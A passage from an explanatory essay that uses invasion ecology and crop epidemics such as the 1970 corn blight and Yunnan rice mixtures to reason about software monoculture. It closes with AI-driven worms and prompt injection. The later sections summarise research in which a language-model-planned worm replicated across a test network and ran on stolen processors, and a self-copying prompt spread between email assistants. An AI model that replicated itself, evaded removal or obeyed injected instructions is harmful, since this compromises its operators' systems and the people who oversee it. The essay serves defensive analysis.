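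This is the best evidence that disturbance makes land easier to invade, and it agrees with other experiments cited by Colautti and colleagues that used equal numbers of seeds. But the plants in the Buxton experiment were British natives that were new only to that site. Davis and colleagues argue that native colonizers and alien invaders get in by the same processes, and they cite a comparison that found no difference in how the two groups function. That justifies using native plants to study how disturbance lets new plants in, but not to predict what an unfamiliar species would do. The researchers also repeated the disturbance every year, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly a disturbed patch would have closed if left alone.

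It also doesn't show how much the supply of seeds matters, because every patch got the same amount. An experiment has to vary both disturbance and supply to show that. Kevin Britton-Simmons and Karen Abbott did this in 2008 with *Sargassum muticum*, an alien seaweed on the Pacific coast of North America. They varied how much of the existing seaweed they cleared from the rock and how many of the invader's propagules reached it. The invasion was most successful when clearing was combined with a large supply of propagules, as the fluctuating-resources theory would suggest. In a case like this, there is no general answer to whether disturbance or arrivals matter more, because the effect of each depends on the amount of the other.

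### Passengers and drivers

Disturbed land often has many alien species and few native ones, but that is not enough to tell whether the aliens caused the natives to decline. Ecologists call an alien species a "driver" if it caused the decline, and a "passenger" if some other change, such as ploughing or the end of regular fires, harmed the natives and let the alien in.

If aliens were generally pushing natives out, plots with more alien species should have fewer native ones. MacDougall and colleagues found this pattern when they pooled all their grassland plots, but found no general tendency like it within individual sites or regions. The overall pattern could arise without competition if some regions have many aliens and few natives for separate reasons. For example, native diversity was lower near towns with higher house prices, presumably because higher prices are a sign of development.

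This favours the passenger explanation only weakly, because counting alien species is a poor way to detect a driver. A single species of grass can smother a plot with no other alien species.

A removal experiment is a more direct test. Researchers remove the alien from some plots, leave it in others, and watch the natives for several years. If the alien was the driver of the natives' decline, the natives should recover where it was removed. If it was only a passenger, they should stay scarce until somebody reverses the original change, and another weed may take the empty space.

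The result can mislead in two ways. Pulling up any dominant plant frees light and nutrients, so a brief burst of growth doesn't prove that the plant's foreign origin mattered. Removing the same amount of native vegetation from other plots would provide a comparison. The natives may also fail to return because none of their seeds reach the plot, even if the alien had driven them out. The researchers therefore need to sow native seeds in half of the cleared plots and half of the uncleared ones.

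In 2005 Andrew MacDougall and Roy Turkington reported the results of an experiment of this kind in a British Columbia oak savanna where people had suppressed the fires and two introduced grasses had taken over. They mowed the grasses in some plots and weeded them out completely in others, and they also added seeds. Many other plants grew or reproduced better without the grasses, so the grasses had been competing with them. But 36 of 79 species didn't respond or declined, and some plants were rare partly because their seeds weren't arriving. The grasses had also been keeping woody plants out.

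MacDougall and Turkington concluded that the grasses were mainly passengers, and that lack of fire was the underlying reason they dominated. The grasses still did some harm, since some plants did better once they were gone. An alien species can get in because of a disturbance and then make it harder for natives to return, so it starts as a passenger and becomes partly a driver. There is much less doubt that the invader was a driver on Guam, because the birds disappeared from forests that were still standing.

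Killing a driver can save the native species, but killing a passenger without restoring the fires, or reversing whatever else has changed, may only open a place for another invader.

### Open for a while

If the fluctuating-resources theory is right, whether grassland is easier to invade than forest depends on when they are compared. Davis and colleagues think that ecologists misled themselves by treating invasibility as a built-in property of a community, when it can change from year to year and even within a year. A forest just after a storm may be easier to invade than a fully grown crop. How long a surplus of resources lasts probably matters too, and *Invasibility of a mesic grassland depends on the time‐scale of fluctuating resources* (2015) reports that it did in a fairly moist grassland.

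Some places can still be more vulnerable than others over the long run, because they open more often or stay open longer. If a farmer ploughs a field every spring and it takes two months to close, it is open about 17% of the time. If a wood loses its canopy in a storm once every fifty years and takes two years to close, it is open 4% of the time. Elton was therefore partly right about farmland, even if the number of species has nothing to do with it, because ploughing makes the field vulnerable again each year. An abandoned server, by contrast, stays open until somebody comes back to it.

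A temporary opening can also have lasting effects. Annual weeds may disappear as the taller plants return, leaving only seeds in the soil until the next disturbance, but a tree that starts growing in the same opening can stay for a century. Someone who surveys the hillside thirty years after the fire will find alien trees in a wood that new seedlings can no longer enter, and may wrongly conclude that the wood is still easy to invade.

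## Do diverse communities resist invaders, and why do monocultures fail?

Elton partly blamed farmland's pests on its lack of variety, which can mean too few species or too little genetic variation within a species. A meadow with few species may leave room for weeds, while a genetically uniform potato field can lose every plant to one blight. Most farmland has both problems, but they can occur separately. An Andean terrace planted with two hundred varieties of potato has few species but is genetically varied, and a plantation of ten tree species, each grown from cuttings of a single parent tree, is fairly rich in species but has no genetic variation within any of them.

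Ecologists have found mixed evidence that species-poor communities are easier to invade, and the results depend heavily on how they study the question. There is much stronger evidence that a disease spreads more easily through uniform hosts.

### The invasion paradox

*The invasion paradox* (Fridley, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2007) reviewed the conflicting evidence on whether species-rich communities keep newcomers out. Large areas with many native species tend to have many alien species too. In small plots, however, alien species are often fewer where there are more native species, especially when researchers set the number of species.

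Diversity can help a community resist invaders even where the most diverse sites have the most invaders. In 2000 Jonathan Levine reported a study of plants growing on clumps of sedge along a California river. The clumps with the most resident species also had the most alien plants. He then cleared some clumps, replanted them with one, three, five, seven or nine resident species, and sowed seeds of alien plants on them. The aliens did worse where there were more resident species. Levine concluded that diversity made a clump harder to invade, but that other conditions, such as a larger supply of seeds, outweighed this effect on the naturally diverse clumps.

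Seed supply is only one possible reason for the positive relationship. Native and alien plants both need water, warmth and decent soil, so a fertile valley can have more of each than a bare mountainside. Some ecologists call this "biotic acceptance", in contrast to biotic resistance. Large areas also contain more kinds of habitat. A county with a marsh, a wood and some sand dunes has native and alien plants suited to each habitat, so it has more of both groups than a county that is all wheat fields. This variation mostly disappears in a plot one metre square, because a plot that size in the marsh contains only marsh plants.

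Fridley and colleagues identified eight processes that can produce either a negative or a positive relationship between the numbers of native and alien species, but no single process that can produce both. Each process is important in some places, so they doubt that a simple general theory is possible. They conclude that regions rich in native species will probably have many aliens, but that losing native species from a particular spot can still make it easier to invade.

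The negative relationship between the numbers of native and alien species in small plots may not require competition between species. Fridley, Brown and Bruno (2004), in *Null Models of Exotic Invasion*, simulated randomly assembled communities and found that counting alone could produce it. Suppose every small plot has room for five plants, all of different species, and a coin toss decides whether each is native or alien. A plot with four natives has one alien, and a plot with one native has four. Plots with more natives always have fewer aliens, even though diversity has done nothing to keep aliens out.

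Larger plots vary more in how many species they hold. If a quarter of the species in every plot are alien, a plot with 20 species has 15 natives and 5 aliens, while one with 60 has 45 natives and 15 aliens. Plots with more natives now have more aliens, again without any effect of natives on aliens.

The researchers tested real plant communities by shuffling the labels "native" and "alien" among the species and comparing the actual pattern with the shuffled ones. The two were very similar. The model does include some competition, because a small plot has limited room and each plant keeps another out of its spot. But a plant takes up the same room whether its neighbours belong to one species or ten, so the negative relationship still isn't evidence that diversity helps.

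### What sown plots show

Experiments avoid much of this trouble because the researchers choose how many species to plant and how many newcomers to sow. In one of the best known, at Cedar Creek in Minnesota, David Tilman and his colleagues planted 147 plots, each three metres square, with between 1 and 24 prairie species drawn at random. Joseph Fargione, Cynthia Brown and Tilman later sowed other species into every plot and reported in 2003 that the newcomers did worse in plots with more resident species, where the residents left less nitrate in the soil.

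Newcomers also did worst among residents of their own kind, as the vacant-niche argument predicts. A legume, for example, had more trouble among legumes than among grasses. This result is better evidence than a survey could provide, because the experimenters chose at random how many species each plot received, so the soil did not affect the number.

But the number of species may matter partly because a plot with more species is more likely to include one that strongly resists invaders. At Cedar Creek, warm-season grasses took up the most nitrate in midsummer and held newcomers back most strongly. If one of the 24 species is especially good at keeping newcomers out, a plot with one random species has a 4% chance of containing it, a plot with 12 has a 50% chance, and a plot with all 24 is certain to contain it. Someone restoring a prairie could get part of the benefit by sowing that grass.

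In a 2004 meta-analysis, Levine, Peter Adler and Stephanie Yelenik concluded that resident species seldom keep alien plants out altogether, but do limit how abundant they become. More diverse communities are not always harder to invade. In the microbial communities that Hu and colleagues studied, the ones with fluctuating populations were both more diverse and easier to invade.

### Two reviews of the same question

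Two 2019 meta-analyses of field studies seemed to disagree about whether the paradox exists. Peng, Kinlock and colleagues (2019), in *Correlation of native and exotic species richness*, combined 204 cases from 101 publications, leaving out experiments. The relationship between native and exotic richness became more positive as plots got larger, but on average it was not negative at any plot size. They concluded that surveys cast doubt on the paradox, because it requires a negative relationship in small plots.

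Tomasetto and colleagues (2019), in *Resolving the invasion paradox*, analyzed 161 relationships between native and alien species richness from 87 field studies. The relationship varied more with plot size than with any other factor they examined, and it was less positive in grassland and in the Australasian region. Much of the remaining variation was between articles or authors, which suggests that the result depends on where researchers choose to work and how they set up their plots.

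The two teams disagree less than they seem to. Both found that plot size matters, and Peng and colleagues also found that results for small plots varied widely. Many individual studies can find a negative relationship even when the average isn't negative. Peng and colleagues could conclude little about the tropics because almost all their surveys came from North America, western Europe and a few other regions.

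MacDougall and colleagues used the same methods at every grassland they surveyed and found no general negative relationship between diversity and invasion within sites. This held even on productive ground and on uniform ground, where ecologists expect competition to be strongest.

None of this contradicts the results from the sown plots. Surveys record whether places with many native species also have many aliens, but only an experiment can show how changing the number of natives affects invasion. If better soil and more seeds favour both groups, they can easily mask a modest effect of diversity in a survey. A negative relationship could equally be an artefact of counting. Such surveys are therefore poor evidence for or against Elton's hypothesis.

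### Half a million forest plots

In *Native diversity buffers against severity of non-native tree invasions*, a much larger study, Delavaux, Crowther and colleagues (2023) tried to separate whether alien trees get in from whether they take over. They started with 471,888 forest plots around the world, of which only 4.9% contained an alien tree. The most common was the black locust, which they counted as alien in 3,976 plots. About 15% of the tropical plots had an alien tree, compared with 5% of the temperate ones. This fits poorly with Elton's original view that rainforests resist invasion, although the data under-represent tropical forests.

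For their main analysis, the researchers used 17,738 plots chosen to balance the world's types of vegetation. They looked for conditions that predicted whether a plot had any alien trees and, in invaded plots, how severe the invasion was. They measured severity as the alien share of tree species and of basal area, the combined cross-sectional area of the trunks.

Plots closer to shipping ports were more likely to contain an alien tree, and distance to a port mattered more than native diversity. Once aliens were present, distance to a port had no significant effect on how severe the invasion was, and native diversity was the most important predictor. Plots with greater native diversity had less severe invasions, whether the researchers measured diversity by evolutionary distance, the trees' traits or the number of species.

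If this is right, both rival explanations are partly correct, because arrivals largely determine where alien species turn up, and resident species help determine how far the aliens take over. Levine, Adler and Yelenik's conclusion about experiments is consistent with this.

The models vary widely in how well they predict invasion, though. Given one invaded and one uninvaded plot, the model of presence would correctly identify the invaded one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models of severity explained about 68% of the variation in the alien share of species, but only 7–14% of the variation in the alien share of basal area.

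Much of that 68% is probably an arithmetic effect. Every invaded plot has at least one alien species by definition. A single alien makes up a third of the species in a plot with two natives and a tenth in a plot with nine, even if the natives do nothing to resist. Delavaux and colleagues say their linear models avoid this bias by using counts of species instead of percentages. That gives species-rich plots more weight, but one alien in ten is still a smaller share than one in three. Basal area is a better measure of how far the aliens have taken over, and the models explain little of its variation.

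The alien trees could also have reduced diversity in the plots they invaded, which would make diverse plots look more resistant than they are. The researchers checked this with plots that foresters had measured both before and after an invasion, and estimated that this effect accounts for at most about 10% of the apparent resistance. Distance to a port is only a rough measure of how many alien trees arrive in an area. For example, the Osage orange, the third most common alien in the data, grows across the interior of North America because farmers have used it there since the 1850s.

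The largest study of diversity and tree invasions excludes every plot with fewer than three tree species. It therefore provides no evidence about monoculture plantations, the forests most similar to a group of identical computers.

### Why one disease can take a whole field

A fungus that attacks crops lives on the resident plants, so it doesn't depend on light or nitrogen they have left unused. Its success depends on how many susceptible plants its spores can reach. That number rises when plants stand closer together and when more of them have the same weakness.

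Suppose spores from each diseased plant land on 30 others, and each susceptible plant they land on has a 10% chance of catching the disease. In a uniform field, each diseased plant at first infects three more. Epidemiologists call this number R. If half the plants are resistant, R falls to 1.5, and if two-thirds are resistant, it falls to 1 and the outbreak fades out.

The share of susceptible plants that eventually catch the disease, z, satisfies a simple equation:

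z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

The term e^(−Rz) is a plant's chance of escaping every diseased plant whose spores might have infected it. Solving the equation for different mixtures gives:

| Susceptible plants in the field | R | Susceptible plants infected | All plants infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 94% | 94% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 58% | 29% |
| 40% | 1.2 | 31% | 13% |
| 33% or fewer | 1 or less | Almost none | Almost none |

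Replacing half the plants with resistant ones cuts the infected share of the field by more than two-thirds, because the remaining susceptible plants are safer too. Planting a uniform field half as densely would also reduce R to 1.5, since the spores would land on 15 plants instead of 30. (The figures assume that spores land at random across the field and that the outbreak has time to run its course.)

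Density helps explain why species-poor grassland can suffer more disease. In 2002 Charles Mitchell, Tilman and James Groth reported that the percentage of leaf area infected by fungi at Cedar Creek was almost three times as high in the average plot with one species as in the average plot with 24. The main reason was that each host species was more abundant in plots with fewer species. The species-poor plots were more vulnerable to both disease and new plants, but for different reasons.

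### The corn blight of 1970

Seed companies produce hybrid corn by planting two inbred lines together so that one pollinates the other. To keep the seed-bearing plants from pollinating themselves, workers used to pull off their pollen-carrying tassels by hand. From the early 1960s, companies saved this cost by using plants with Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, which stopped the tassels from producing working pollen. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and corn inherits it from the seed-bearing parent.

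An estimated 85–90% of the corn grown in the United States in 1970 contained the Texas cytoplasm, according to Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem*, a Purdue University account of the 1970 and 1971 seasons. Southern corn leaf blight had been a minor disease in the country until a new form of the fungus, race T, emerged that was especially destructive to this corn. Race T appeared in scattered fields in Illinois, Indiana and Iowa in 1969. It spread rapidly through the southeastern states between February and June 1970, and moist winds then carried its spores north. By late August it had reached Minnesota and Ontario. In favourable weather it could kill a susceptible plant in 10 to 14 days.

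Farmers harvested about 700 million bushels less than the 4.8 billion forecast, a loss of nearly 15%. Bauer attributes the shortfall to blight combined with severe drought in some areas, so the blight's share is uncertain. Pataky (2020), a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, reports that yield fell 16% from the year before, mostly because of the blight. AgWeb's *When the Corn Died* puts the loss at 25% of the crop. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, puts the cost at $1 billion, unadjusted for inflation.

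Before the epidemic, a small experiment on a related disease had linked susceptibility to the Texas cytoplasm. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (2025) describes how researchers noticed that plants with this cytoplasm were badly blighted while their male counterparts nearby were hardly affected. They then planted inbred lines that were genetically identical except for their cytoplasm, and only those with the Texas cytoplasm were susceptible.

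The American crop was therefore not a single variety. In the spring of 1970 the Illinois plant pathologist Art Hooker wrote that seed companies were using many different inbred lines, which gave the hybrids some genetic variability. A farmer who planted five hybrids from five companies might have thought he had spread his risk, but race T could attack all five if they had the Texas cytoplasm. Rosenzweig, who uses the epidemic to explain the risk of software monocultures, says that more than 70% of American farmers grew the same variety. Correcting this strengthens his comparison, because computers that differ in many ways can also share a single flaw.

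The epidemic also required more than uniformity. Farmers had grown corn with the Texas cytoplasm for years without such losses, because race T hadn't yet arrived. In 1971 they still planted a lot of it, although resistant seed was more plentiful than anyone had expected, and the fungus had survived the winter in the Corn Belt. But the weather from mid-July to mid-August was cool and dry. By late August only about 5% of the monitored acreage was severely infected, and the country had record corn yields that year. Bauer considers the weather the most important reason.

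Balint-Kurti and Pataky (2024), in *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, argue that the epidemic was an unusual and unlucky consequence of a useful technology, whereas textbooks often say that breeders ignored the danger of uniform crops. Bauer partly supports them, saying that nobody knew about the susceptibility when breeders adopted the cytoplasm. But Bruns says that the new race had turned up in the Philippines in 1961, nine years before the epidemic.

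Balint-Kurti and Pataky also point out that the epidemic lasted only one year, which matters more for the comparison with software than whether the breeders deserve blame. Pathologists had identified the cause and a potential solution by late summer 1970. Two years later, after one cycle of seed production, the solution was in place and the average yield was 10% higher than ever before. The uniform trait made the crop vulnerable, but it also meant that researchers had only one thing to fix. If the breeders were merely unlucky, that is a reason for more caution about uniformity, because nobody can check a crop or a program for an undiscovered weakness.

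### Mixing the rice

*Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (Zhu et al., 2000) describes a large test of one remedy, mixing varieties in the same field. Researchers and farmers in Yunnan, in southwestern China, planted rice varieties susceptible to blast, the crop's main fungal disease, together with resistant ones. They did this in all the rice fields of five townships in 1998 and ten in 1999, except for some single-variety plots kept for comparison. Blast was 94% less severe on the susceptible varieties in the mixtures than on the same varieties grown alone, and their yield was 89% higher.

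The trial was unusually realistic because it covered whole townships. In a small experiment, spores from surrounding uniform fields would keep blowing into a mixed plot, so the experiment could underestimate the benefit of mixing.

However, the mixtures both put resistant plants among the susceptible ones and moved the susceptible plants further apart, so the trial can't separate the effect of resistance from that of lower density. Farmers would presumably still choose a mixture over wider spacing, because it fills the gaps with rice they can sell.

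Less disease may not explain all of the higher yield. ECHO, an agricultural charity, notes that the taller sticky rice may have caught more light when it grew among shorter plants. In 2001 farmers in Sichuan tried the method on more than 3,000 hectares during a drought that kept blast low even on susceptible rice. Rice Today reports that the mixtures still yielded 0.5 to 1 tonne per hectare more than hybrid rice alone. A rainstorm knocked over sticky rice grown alone but not the sticky rice in the mixtures.

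Farmers in the Yunnan trial had stopped using fungicide by the end of the second year, but some combinations of varieties gave no protection against blast. Planting two varieties instead of one doesn't help if both have the same weakness, as the corn farmers with several hybrids had discovered.

### Beyond two famous crops

The corn and rice cases are famous partly because their results were dramatic, so collections of less dramatic studies are a better guide to how much uniformity usually matters. *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?* (Gibson and Nguyen, 2020) combined 2,004 measurements from 102 studies. In experiments, diversity reduced parasitism by about half for crops and about a fifth for other hosts. In natural populations, there was no consistent relationship between diversity and parasitism, with strong correlations in both directions.

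Parasites may change how diverse a natural population is. If a disease kills the most common type of host, the survivors will be more varied than before, so a badly infected population can end up more diverse than a healthy one. Surveys of native and alien plants have the same problem, because researchers see the result of a long history and have to guess at the cause.

A 2019 meta-analysis by Ekroth, Rafaluk-Mohr and King concluded that genetic diversity limits parasites' success outside agriculture. *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model*, a newer study of 211 measurements, mostly from animals, found that greater diversity modestly reduced parasites' average success, by 0.29 standard deviations. If success follows a bell curve, parasites would do worse in a random diverse population than in a random uniform one about 58% of the time.

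The same study found that diversity had no significant effect on how much parasites' success varied. This is almost the reverse of the imaginary company with ten operating systems, where diversity left the average loss unchanged but made a total loss much rarer. The study doesn't support the claim that diversity protects living hosts against the worst case, but it doesn't rule it out either, because its estimate for relative variability ranges from 26% lower to 42% higher.

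Alien pests, like diseases, can exploit uniform hosts. *Tree Diversity Limits the Impact of an Invasive Forest Pest* concludes that mixing chestnuts with other trees can reduce the damage from *Dryocosmus kuriphilus*, an insect that makes galls on chestnut trees. Which species grew in a wood and how they were arranged mattered more than how many there were. Chestnuts in a wood with ten other kinds of tree may be safer from the insect than those in a pure plantation simply because they are harder to reach.

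### Which kind of uniformity software has

A software monoculture is much more like the cornfield than the species-poor meadow, because a worm depends on a shared flaw rather than unused resources. Geer's comparison with crops was therefore apt, and experiments on species richness in grassland are mostly irrelevant to it.

Malware that mines cryptocurrency is a partial exception, because it competes for the victim's processor, and some of it deletes rival mining programs. But a machine's resistance would depend on how busy it was or which programs were already running. Replacing half of a company's Windows computers with Linux ones wouldn't create that kind of competition.

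As with the corn blight, the risk to computers depends on whether they share the particular flaw an attacker uses, not on how many brands there are. In December 2021 a serious flaw became public in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to keep records of their activity. Companies all over the world had built it into their products, so a customer who bought from five suppliers could have had the same flaw in all five products. Conversely, computers that all run Windows but arrange their memory differently don't share the weakness exploited by a worm that relies on a fixed memory address.

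The rice mixtures worked partly because spores from a diseased plant land on a limited number of other plants. A computer worm that tries internet addresses at random has no such limit. Slammer, a worm of this kind, infected at least 75,000 computers and reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes, according to measurements published in 2003 by David Moore and colleagues. It spread this fast even though only about one in 57,000 of the 4.3 billion possible addresses led to a victim. Halving the number of vulnerable computers would have slowed Slammer at first, but it would still have found most of the rest.

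Mixing operating systems therefore protects the computers that don't have the flaw, but may do very little for those that have it. In Yunnan, the susceptible plants benefited as well. To protect the vulnerable computers too, a company would also have to limit how many machines an infected computer can reach, for example by putting firewalls between its departments.

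## Do AI agents need uniform targets, and what lets them persist?

Mixing software can stop a fixed-exploit worm by leaving it too few machines with the flaw it needs, but it hinders an adaptive attacker much less. A toy calculation with invented numbers shows the difference:

new infections per infected machine = contacts × average chance of success

The result is R, as in the calculation for crop blight, so the infection dies out if it is below 1. Contacts are the other machines that an infected machine attacks before somebody cleans it up. Suppose that each infected machine has 2.5 contacts:

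| Attacker | Network | Average chance of success | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-exploit worm | Every machine has the flaw | 1 | 2.5 |
| Fixed-exploit worm | A third of the machines have the flaw | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Adaptive attacker | Three equally common platforms | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Adaptive attacker | One hardened platform | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The adaptive attacker's chances on the three platforms are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, which average 0.5. Mixing the machines stops the worm but not the adaptive attacker, which fails on the hardened network even though every machine there is identical. Its success depends more on how hard the machines are to break into than on how varied they are. Standardizing the three-platform company on its weakest platform would raise R to 1.5, while standardizing on its strongest would lower R to 1.

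The calculation leaves out several things, including that a fixed-exploit worm can carry more than one exploit, as Nimda did. With one for each platform, it would score 2.5 on the mixed network too. Diversity therefore stops such worms only when extra exploits are too expensive or difficult to obtain.

An adaptive attacker can also learn. If it has a 50% chance against the first machine of a given kind and an 80% chance against each identical one after that, its R on a uniform network rises towards 2. But it is slower than a worm that repeats the same attack. If it has time to attack only 1.5 machines on average before somebody cleans up the machine it is running on, its R on the mixed network falls to 0.75. Firewalls between departments would also help, because they reduce the number of machines either kind of attacker can contact.

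### A worm that adapts

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested a worm of this kind on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux servers, Windows servers and simple internet-connected devices. An unmodified open-weight language model from 2025, which anyone could download and run, planned the worm's attacks. The model was small enough to run on a single graphics processor and was well short of the state of the art.

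The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. Each run started from one machine, and the worm had no human help. On average the worm correctly identified 31.3 flaws, took full control of 23.1 machines and started working copies of itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. Those copies made further copies, for about five generations on average. Because the worm could change its own code, the researchers inspected the machines directly as well as reading its logs.

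The paper also reports that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but by the paper's own counts the worm controlled 23.1 of 33 machines, or 70%. The 73.8% figure seems to be the share of detected flaws that the worm exploited, 23.1 out of 31.3.

A worm can therefore spread through a mixed network without relying on a flaw that every machine shares. Only 44% of the worm's attempts to take control succeeded, but its copies kept attacking machines that earlier attempts had failed to take. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, three attempts on each machine would take 82% of the machines and five would take 94%. The worm took 70% in a week, so some machines were probably much harder for it to take than others.

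The worm's success rate ranged from about a third to 72%, depending on the kind of weakness. It was worse at taking control on Windows than on Linux, which Guan and colleagues attribute partly to what the model had learned in training. This worm might therefore have done worse on a network of only Windows machines than on the mixed one, the reverse of what happened with the worms of 2003.

The same worm could also exploit new flaws. The researchers set up three more machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. Using public information, the worm took control in 41 of 67 attempts. Patching a fixed list of flaws would therefore not be enough to stop it.

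The test network was much easier to attack than a well-run company's. Every machine had at least one planted flaw and could reach every other machine, and the network had no antivirus software, active firewalls or intrusion monitoring. If only a fifth of the machines had a usable flaw and the worm still broke into 70% of those, its average chance of success would be 14%, and with 2.5 contacts its R would be only 0.35.

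The researchers also didn't run the worm on a uniform network, so nobody can say whether the mixture of machines slowed it down, sped it up or made no difference.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the worm could survive if people were trying to remove it, because nobody was. Even a worm that infects one new machine a month will eventually fill a network if no one cleans the machines. In the main runs, the copies also used processors that the researchers supplied, so they didn't have to keep themselves running on stolen ones. In a separate test, they managed to do so in 22 of 32 attempts. That result is more worrying than the number of infected machines, because a worm that carries its own model doesn't depend on an AI company that could cut off its access.

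The worm took about five days to reach half the network, so defenders would have had some time to react. Slammer, by comparison, infected most vulnerable computers within ten minutes. Guan and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as models and processors get faster.

### The price of attacking rare software

Some people run unusual software partly because attackers don't bother with it. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) explains why that used to be sensible. An attacker has to study a program, write an attack and check that it works, which costs about as much for a program with a hundred users as for one with a hundred million, so attackers concentrated on popular software. The paper argues that AI agents reduce these fixed costs so much that rare software becomes worth attacking too.

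Suppose a criminal can make $100 from each of the imaginary company's 1,000 computers. Working out an attack on one operating system costs $50,000, and using it costs another $1 per computer. If all the computers run the same system, the criminal spends $51,000 to make $100,000. If the company has ten systems with 100 computers each, attacking any one of them costs $50,100 and brings in only $10,000, so the criminal leaves the company alone.

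Now suppose an AI agent can work out an attack for $500. The criminal could break into the whole uniform company for $1,500 and the whole mixed one for $6,000, and would make $100,000 either way. Diversity still makes the attack four times as expensive, but it no longer deters the criminal.

The criminal can also profit even if most attempts fail. If only one attempt in ten worked, each successful break-in would cost about $5,100 on average and bring in $10,000. Zhuo and colleagues therefore think that AI agents don't need to be expert hackers to be effective, at least for a criminal who will take money from any victim, but a spy who needs one particular file can't move on to an easier target.

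These prices are invented, and real ones are hard to establish. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, mentions earlier estimates of the cost of an offensive operation that differ by a factor of a million. He also points out that each failed attack gives defenders a chance to notice the attacker, trace the attack and warn others.

AI can also lower defenders' costs. Lohn examined nine common arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and found that AI would strengthen some on each side and weaken others. Small organizations can't afford large security teams, but if expert-level AI became widely available, they could set up their defences as well as the best-protected companies do. Lohn thinks they might even become harder to attack than large companies, because there are fewer ways into their systems.

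Defenders also have better access to computing power. They can use as much as they can pay for, whereas an intruder has to use the victim's machines or communicate with a computer elsewhere, and either could expose it. Guan and colleagues' worm used its victims' processors without trying to hide it. A real attacker would try, but a busy graphics processor is hard to hide from someone who is looking.

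The maker of a program with a hundred users probably couldn't pay experts to search it for flaws, but might be able to pay for an AI agent to do so. Attackers still have an advantage in rare software, because they only need to find a flaw, while defenders also need somebody to write a patch and users to install it. If the maker abandoned the program years ago, nobody is likely to write that patch.

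Cheaper expertise could also help organizations afford more diverse software. Continental Airlines stayed with Windows because each additional system would have needed its own specialists, which would be less of a problem with an AI agent that could run any of them. Lohn suggests that developers could ask AI to vary its designs deliberately, which is hard to arrange with human programmers.

However, the company with ten operating systems would still have a monoculture if it used the same AI model to write its software and guard all ten. Lohn warns that the model's usual settings and coding patterns could then become a weakness that every system shares.

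### When the targets are agents

AI agents can also be the targets. Suppose thousands of companies use assistants that read and act on their email, and most of these assistants run on a few base models (general-purpose models that companies adapt for their own products). An attacker can hide instructions in an email in the hope that the assistant will obey them. This is called prompt injection. Guan and colleagues describe earlier work in which Stav Cohen and co-authors wrote a prompt that copied itself from one AI email assistant to another.

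An attack that sends the same text to every assistant is much more like the worms of 2003 than an adaptive attacker, because it spreads only if enough assistants have the same weakness. Uniformity could therefore matter less for ordinary computers, because attackers can adapt to them, but more for the assistants that run on them.

How much it matters depends on whether the assistants make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which studies AI forecasts, cites a 2021 argument by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan that institutions using the same model lose the benefit of having several decision-makers, because they are all wrong in the same cases. If three assistants each miss 10% of malicious messages and decide by majority vote, they will let through 2.8% of those messages when their mistakes are independent and 10% when they always make the same mistakes.

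Buying from different AI companies may not prevent uniformity. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. On one set of test questions, they matched in about 60% of those cases. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would match a third of the time. A company with assistants from three suppliers could be in the same position as the farmers who planted several hybrids that all had the Texas cytoplasm.

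*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models can appear too similar merely because some questions are harder than others, which may explain some of this similarity. Suppose two models are always right on the easy half of a test and right 60% of the time on the hard half. Each is right 80% of the time overall, so if their mistakes were unrelated across the whole test, both would be wrong on 4% of the questions. But because all their mistakes fall in the hard half, both will be wrong on 8%, even if their mistakes within that half are unrelated.

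If a malicious email fools both models, the damage is the same whether they share a flaw or the email would have fooled almost any model, but the cause matters for prevention. Switching to a different model could help if the two learned the same bad habit from the same data, but not much if the email is hard for every model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) studies the limits of a more direct remedy, which is to find models that are accurate on their own and seldom wrong together. This may be possible because many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases.

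These studies mostly cover ordinary mistakes, whereas an attacker chooses questions deliberately. Two models could disagree about nearly everything and still share the one weakness an attacker has found. But assistants that run on the same model can have different instructions, tools and permissions. If an email takes over two assistants, one that can only draft replies will do much less harm than one that can make payments.

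### What keeps a population going

Boudry objected that people, not AI, decide which systems last. Crawley and Tanaka offer a way to work out when he would be wrong. In their model, a population of agents spends each round trying to add to itself, and three quantities determine whether it grows:

- p is the chance that the attempt succeeds.
- κ is the number of agents that a success adds for each existing agent.
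- μ is the fraction of agents that the population loses in each round.

With N agents, the expected additions are κpN and the expected losses are μN, so

change in N per round = N(κp − μ)

The population grows if p is greater than μ/κ. For example, if it loses 10% of its agents each round (μ = 0.1) and a success adds one new agent for every two existing ones (κ = 0.5), the critical value is 0.1/0.5 = 0.20, so the population grows only if more than 20% of its attempts succeed. If μ is at least as large as κ, the population can't grow even when every attempt succeeds.

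Agents that work separately have the same chance of success however many there are, so a declining population of 10,000 shrinks by the same percentage each round as a population of ten. If agents work together, each one's chance of success can rise with their number, and a large population can grow where a small one would disappear. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who reported with Edith Bowen in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. The effect is one reason propagule pressure matters so much, and it means that the failure of a small release doesn't show that an island is safe.

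Crawley and Tanaka treat an attack as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. More agents can search deeper, but each additional level has several times as many branches as the one before, so adding agents helps slowly. If n agents succeed with probability p₀, a population of N succeeds with probability

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/n)^(−β)

The exponent β, the collaboration gain, measures how much extra agents help. Setting p(N) equal to the critical value c, which is μ/κ, gives the number of agents at which the population stops shrinking and starts to grow:

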